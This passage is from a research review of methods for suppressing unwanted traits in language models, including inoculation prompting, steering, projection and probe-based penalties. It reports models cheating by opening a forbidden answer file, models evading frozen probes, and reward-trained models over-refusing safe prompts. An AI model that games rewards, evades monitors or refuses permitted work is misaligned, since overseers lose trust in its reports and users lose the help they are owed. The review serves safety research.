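Inoculation prompting supplies the trait through an instruction in the training prompts, such as a request to answer with malice. If the instruction accounts for the bad answers, training does less to make the model malicious in general. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the method cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production setting for reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards). Anthropic has started using the method to train its Claude models.

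To compare the two methods fairly, Grant and colleagues chose settings at which the model still learned about half of the capitalisation. For inoculation, this meant using three prompts, with one picked at random for each training example. The resulting evil score was 31.6, almost the same as with preventative steering. The score was 1.7 with a single fixed prompt and 75.7 with a set of ten. The single prompt was more effective but less selective, because it also blocked nearly all of the capitalisation.

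The methods differed much more when the model was already evil. Compared with ordinary training, inoculation with three prompts lowered the score by only 0.7 points, while steering lowered it by 61. The loss and gradient before any training help explain the difference. The inoculation prompts lowered the average loss on the evil answers from 3.70 to 3.36 and reduced the gradient's push towards the trait almost to zero. Steering at a strength of 2 raised the loss to 3.97 and reversed the push. A prompt that makes bad answers less surprising leaves the model less to learn from them, but does little to make it unlearn a trait it already has. An oversized steering vector makes training push against the trait.

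Neither method was better in every case. At matched settings in Llama-3.1-8B, inoculation held the evil score to 0.9, while steering held it to 55.8. Inoculation also did better against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B, with a score of 60.7.

The prompts that bring back the trained behaviour in an inoculated model can be hard to predict. Dubiński and colleagues found that even some apparently unrelated prompts, which shared only a few words with the training instruction, brought it back. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts recover more of the behaviour when their activations are closer to those of the training instruction. Similarity between activations predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between texts, so developers could use it to choose which prompts to test.

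Preventative steering has an obvious trigger of its own, since adding the direction back restores the conditions of training. With both methods, the evil score also depends on the system prompt used in training. When Grant and colleagues tested with a different system prompt, the score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 after preventative steering and from 31.6 to 1.2 after inoculation.

### When steering away increases misalignment

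The last row of the one-dimensional example also has a counterpart in real models. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice while subtracting the persona direction at three adjacent layers. They stopped subtracting it before testing the finished models. The results come from three training seeds, with 800 answers per run:

| Direction subtracted during training | Misaligned answers, 7B | Misaligned answers, 32B |
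|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 19.2% |
| Persona | 49.7% | 28.4% |
| Random, equal size | 15.5% to 19.4% | 12.0% |

Subtracting the persona direction increased misalignment in every seed, while a random direction never did, so the increase depended on the specific direction rather than on disturbing the activations in general. Doubling the steering strength did not increase misalignment further in the one 32-billion-parameter seed tested at two strengths, where 33.5% of answers were misaligned at a strength of 2 and 31.3% at a strength of 4.

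In Drake and Eberstadt's account, the persona is only a shortcut for learning insecure code. They argue that because bad medical advice is openly harmful, the persona is part of what the model learns when trained on it. If steering pushes against the persona, training compensates by strengthening it.

Some evidence supports this distinction. In models already fully fine-tuned on four datasets, the slope of the training loss along the persona direction was 0.004 for insecure code, 0.106 for extreme sports, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose in the same order, from 0.1% to 21.7%. But the evidence covers only four datasets with one seed each, and the measurement requires a model that has already been trained.

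The explanation is also hard to test by comparing their own successes and failures. The projection that reduced misalignment was applied during LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, while the subtraction that increased it was applied during full fine-tuning on medical advice. The opposite results could come from the data, the training method or the intervention.

The choice between subtracting the direction and projecting it out probably matters a good deal. A model can overcome a fixed subtraction by producing a larger component along the direction, but this doesn't work against projection, which removes the component whatever its size. Consistent with this, Nadaf found that projecting out a persona subspace during LoRA training on bad financial advice, which is also openly harmful, left no misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt's warning that removing the direction can backfire on such data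 is therefore better supported for subtraction than for projection.

The paper also tests whether adding the persona direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code would install the misalignment. It did not, and at 32 billion parameters, 0.50% of answers were misaligned both with and without steering. The paper takes this as evidence that pushing a model along the direction is not enough to make it misaligned. But the one-dimensional example predicts no increase even if the direction were enough, because adding it during training reduces the need to learn it.

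A developer who wants less of a trait in the finished model should therefore not subtract its direction during training and then stop subtracting it afterwards. Leaving the subtraction on wouldn't help either, because the model in the example would show a trait level of 1, the same as after ordinary training.

### Two effects of ablation

Projection can act as preventative steering. The cautious model in the earlier example starts at −1 along the trait direction. Deleting the component moves its activations to 0, which changes the input to later layers in the same way as adding 1. If the activations started at +1, deletion would move them away from the trait.

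Casademunt and colleagues therefore divided the ablation in CAFT, their projection method, into a forward effect on the activations and a gradient effect on what the weights can learn. They tested each in the two models from their original experiments on insecure code:

- For the forward effect, they deleted the component but let gradients pass as if it were still there.
- For the gradient effect, they left the activations intact and deleted only the gradient's component along the direction.

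In one model, the forward effect alone worked nearly as well as full CAFT. In the other, it did nothing to reduce misalignment, but the gradient effect alone recovered most of the benefit. The paper does not establish why the two models differed.

One possible reason is that the forward version keeps pushing the weights to write the trait direction, even though the deletion cancels every increase. Any such increases then show up when the projection stops. The forward version should work only if deleting the component makes the bad data easier to fit, as preventative steering does, and so reduces the pressure to learn the trait.

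The gradient effect is not reliable either. Grant and colleagues trained on malicious answers for one epoch while deleting the gradient's component along the evil direction at every layer, and the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the deletion. The deletion may work better when training on insecure code, because a model can learn to write insecure code without adopting the evil persona.

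A developer can check for the forward effect before training by measuring the original model's average component along the direction, m. If m is well below zero, projection will partly act as preventative steering. Replacing each component with m instead of zero,

h′ = h − (h·v − m)v

removes this shift on average but still stops later layers from using changes along v. Training once with each version would show how much of the protection comes from steering.

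## Penalising a trait through a probe or a reward

Projection and steering act on a model's activations while it learns from a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. A developer can run a probe on each answer and penalise those that score highly for an unwanted trait. This helps when a good answer is hard to specify but a probe can detect a bad one.

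The most important choice is whether to let gradients pass through the probe's score. If gradients pass through, training can lower the score by changing the activations the probe reads. Otherwise, the score acts only as a reward, and training lowers it by changing what the model writes.

### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model writes an answer y with probability p(y), and the probe gives that answer a score c(y). The penalty is the average score over the answers the model writes. Fel and colleagues split its gradient into two terms, which in simplified form are

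gradient of the penalty = average of [c(y) × ∇log p(y)] + average of ∇c(y)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The left-hand term is about text. Reducing it makes high-scoring answers less probable. The right-hand term is about activations. It leaves the answer as it is and changes the score that the answer receives.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are harmful, and the probe gives harmful answers a score of 2 and harmless ones a score of 0. The average is 1. Training could reduce it to 0.2 by making only 10% of the answers harmful. It could also leave the answers unchanged and change the activations until harmful answers score 0.4. The penalty falls by the same amount either way, but only the change in the answers makes the model safer.

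A developer can remove the activation term by treating the score as a constant when computing the weight updates. The activations still change during training, so the probe may gradually become less accurate. To keep this from affecting the reward, the developer can run the probe on a frozen model that reads the answers. The model in training can then influence its score only through the words it writes. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to reduce hallucination, with the original model as the frozen one. Its probes learned to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked factual claims by searching the web.

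The penalties in BLOCK-EM and the Safety-Direction Penalty have only the activation term, because their training text comes from a dataset. They are meant to change behaviour by changing activations, which leaves more room for training to route around the penalty.

### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues compared these options in a version of Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same problem and makes the above-average ones more likely. The prompt gives only a range for the target. The exact target is in a separate file, which the prompt tells the model not to open.

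A correct answer earns a reward of 1 on the first attempt and 0.9 on the second, and failure earns nothing. The model can get the full reward by opening the forbidden file. It can also get it without cheating, by learning from experience that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

To penalise cheating, the researchers used either a probe trained on permitted and forbidden file accesses or a difference of means from honest and cheating solutions to software tasks. They scored each attempt by its highest-scoring token and reduced the reward of attempts that scored above the average for their group of 32.

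Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. Penalising a random direction made no difference. Every penalty based on a real probe or trait direction suppressed the cheating within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the problems honestly. This was true whether or not gradients passed through the score, and also when a frozen reference model supplied the score.

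Discarding the attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs. Training neither rewards nor penalises a discarded attempt.

Letting gradients pass through the probe's score damaged the original probe without suppressing cheating any better than the other penalties. Fel and colleagues tested this probe on file accesses it had not seen, using balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5. After 150 updates, its accuracy had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57 when gradients passed through the score, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for the other penalties. Refitted probes reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

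The effect of the penalties also carried over to chess puzzles, which the models had not trained on. Here the forbidden file contained the best move:

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Solved the puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 26% |
| Trained on Countdown without a penalty | 99% | 1% |
| Penalised using its own activations | At most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Penalised using a frozen reference model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

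The frozen reference model was the larger Qwen3.6-35B, which may explain part of its advantage.

All of these results except those for filtering are averages over three seeds, which makes them more reliable than most in this area. But a penalty could work more easily in this game because an honest solution earned as much reward as cheating. Once the model had learned the honest method, it had nothing to gain from cheating in a way the probe would miss. A model trained on a dataset of bad advice has no honest way to do equally well in training.

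### Frozen and updated probes

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues let gradients pass through the probe's score and asked whether the probe should change during training. They used Mistral 7B Instruct and a version of Llama 3 8B that had lost most of its ability to refuse, both of which readily comply with harmful requests.

At each of 50 steps, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts. If z is the probe's score for a token, with positive scores meaning harmful, the loss for that token was

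max(0, 1 + z)

A token stops adding to the loss once its score reaches −1. The only other training signal was a KL term that kept the model close to the original on ordinary instructions.

The researchers either froze the probe, updated it after every step starting from its current weights, or discarded it after every step and trained a new one. The table gives results for a single linear probe. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a judge model's ratings of answers to 40 new harmful prompts:

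| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | AUROC of a refitted probe, Mistral | AUROC of a refitted probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| New at every step | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

With a frozen probe, the loss fell to zero while the models remained harmful, because the activations for both harmful and harmless answers moved past the probe's fixed threshold. Updating the probe makes this shift much less useful. Libon and colleagues refitted the probe to the same 1,500 labelled answers each time, using the current model's activations. If training shifts all the activations equally, the threshold moves with them, so the model probably has to write answers that resemble the harmless examples to lower the loss. Refreshing a penalised direction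 relies on the same idea.

Training new probes from scratch was not consistently better or worse than updating the existing ones. It did better for Llama with one probe, but worse with a set of 16 nonlinear probes, where the harmfulness scores were 0.22 for new probes and 0.05 for updated ones.

The models became less harmful but did not learn to refuse. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model explained that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked compliant but contained nothing usable, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe's loss penalises harmful answers without specifying what should replace them.

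Results for honesty were better in this respect. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B against probes for deception, then pressured it to contradict its beliefs. The share of prompts on which it stayed honest rose from 47% to 63% after training with single probes, and to 75% with the best set of probes. Its answers remained coherent and often corrected a false premise in the request.

However, the safety gains were easily lost. Fine-tuning the Llama model trained with 16 updated probes on just 400 harmless conversations raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct only from 0.11 to 0.12. The probe training may have made only a small change to a model that was still harmful underneath, though Libon and colleagues did not test this explanation. A developer would need to repeat the safety tests after any further fine-tuning.

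### Using the score as a reward

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and compared the updated probe's loss with a reward. For the reward, they took the difference of means between harmful and safe answers in a frozen copy of the original model. Each token's penalty depended on its own score and the scores of later tokens, with nearer tokens counting more. No gradient passed through the scores.

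| Measure | Original model | Updated probe, gradients through the score | Frozen-model reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, Mistral | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Harmfulness, Llama | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| New safe prompts answered, Mistral | 91% | 91% | 67% |
| New safe prompts answered, Llama | 89% | 86% | 81% |
| AUROC of the original probe, Mistral | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of the original probe, Llama | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

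The reward reduced harmfulness more than the probe loss did and kept the original probe working, but it also made the models refuse more safe requests. Fel and colleagues chose the least harmful checkpoint that kept 95% of the original benchmark performance and answered at least 80% of a separate set of safe prompts. The reward-trained Mistral model answered 80% of these prompts, while the probe-trained one answered 98%, so part of the gap in harmfulness may come from extra refusals. Still, no strength of the probe loss brought harmfulness below 0.15 while meeting both conditions.

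The probe loss may also do more damage to ordinary answers than its low refusal rate suggests. Libon and colleagues found that their models refused at most 6% of safe prompts. When Fel and colleagues ran the same method for the full 50 updates, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but the models answered only 36% to 52% of safe prompts. The two studies used different checkpoints and may have scored responses differently, since broken text is neither a refusal nor an answer. Developers should count useful answers as well as refusals.

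Two further comparisons suggest that the gradient damages the original probe. When Fel and colleagues used a probe's score as a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. They also added a term to a loss computed on the frozen model, and this term's gradient passed through the trained model's activations. Adding it lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each setting had only one seed, but the results agree with the Countdown results.

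Even with a frozen model, the reward is not safe to optimise indefinitely. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, the harmfulness score was still 0.01 and the original probe still worked. But the models had begun answering harmful prompts with long moralising passages or strings of refusal phrases, and they answered only 40% and 58% of safe prompts. Training could not change how the frozen model scored an answer, so it pushed the models towards text that scored as safe. Fel and colleagues conclude that the reward still needs a limit on answer length or on how far the trained model moves from the original.

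### Reducing toxicity with a small model

Researchers can also use a probe to select training examples, which keeps its score out of the gradient without requiring reinforcement learning. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic online comments. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic replies to each comment, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a classifier that read only the text.

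Training with the probe reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%, and training with the text classifier reduced them to 11%. The probe used for training had an AUROC of 0.977 afterwards. Probes not used in training scored 0.938 on the probe-trained model and 0.866 on the classifier-trained model. Refitted probes scored 0.926 on the first and 0.770 on the second, so toxicity became harder to detect with probes in the classifier-trained model, even though its training used no probe.

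Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning from a probe's preferences encourages a model to preserve the features the probe reads. The result could also be noise, because they used one seed and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. It does show that leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee they will keep working.

They also tested a penalty much closer to the ones in earlier sections. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, with gradients passing through a frozen probe. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, and the penalty reduced this only to 35%. The penalty did little harm to monitoring. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, with AUROCs of 0.942 to 0.958 compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while refitted probes scored 0.957 to 0.973.

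### The objection to training on a monitor

Many safety researchers think developers should not train on their monitors at all. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. A monitor is useful because training has not optimised the evidence it gives about a model. If training rewards a low score, it may favour models that misbehave without raising the score, so that the developer can no longer detect the misbehaviour with the monitor. The frozen probes in the harmfulness experiments failed in this way.

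Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that this is a reason to study the technique rather than rule it out. He is unsure whether using it on frontier models would do more good than harm, but thinks it could plausibly be very helpful for safety. He expects it to be hard to fit into current frontier training systems, so he sees the research as a long-term bet with little immediate risk.

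The experiments support a weaker form of the objection. Training through a probe's score often makes that probe unreliable, but a refitted linear probe can usually still detect the concept. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a deception detector can produce models that evade it, but can also produce honest models if the detector penalty and KL regularisation are both strong enough.

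In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, without using a probe in the training. This produced 138 versions. Probes trained on the original models could still separate harmful from harmless requests in every version. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore need not ruin a probe, which makes it more likely that the gradient caused the large losses in the other experiments.

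However, some of these models complied with most harmful requests. A readable concept shows only that the developer still has something to monitor, not that the model behaves well.

Refitting is also a weaker remedy than the AUROCs suggest, because a new probe needs labelled examples. For toxicity or harmful instructions, a person or a judge model can label the text. Deception is harder to label, because a false answer may look like a sincere one. Libon and colleagues took their labelled examples from the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, a dataset for testing lie detectors. New probes trained on these examples reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on similar ones, but only 0.69 to 0.72 on prompts that put the model under pressure to lie. The original model's probe reached only 0.73 on those prompts, so training did little damage to a monitor that was already not very good at the task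 that mattered.

Several of the tests also use text that the trained model did not write. Fel and colleagues passed a fixed set of harmful and safe answers through each trained model and checked whether a probe could separate the two. In Countdown, they used attempts by the original model. These tests show whether a probe can still detect familiar misbehaviour in the trained model's representations, but they could miss a new kind that appears only in the model's own answers.

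A developer also can't rely on a second probe of the same kind that is kept out of training. In the harmfulness experiments, the original probe deteriorated even when training used updated probes that had moved away from it. A monitor that works differently, such as a separate model that reads the answers, is less affected by changes in the activations, but training can still produce text that it misjudges.

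The evidence also comes from small models and short runs. The Countdown experiment used a 9-billion-parameter model, three seeds and 150 updates. Fel and colleagues' harmfulness results come from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with one seed per setting and mostly 50 updates per run. Libon and colleagues' largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Wehner and Fritz's had one billion. Fel and colleagues say it is an open question whether concepts will stay readable in frontier models after much longer training.

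If a developer decides to use a probe anyway, the safer default is to use its score as a reward, without passing gradients through the score. This suppressed the unwanted behaviour at least as well as a loss through the activations in both of Fel and colleagues' experiments, and did much less damage to the original probe. If only the loss is practical, the developer should update the probe throughout training and assume the original no longer works.
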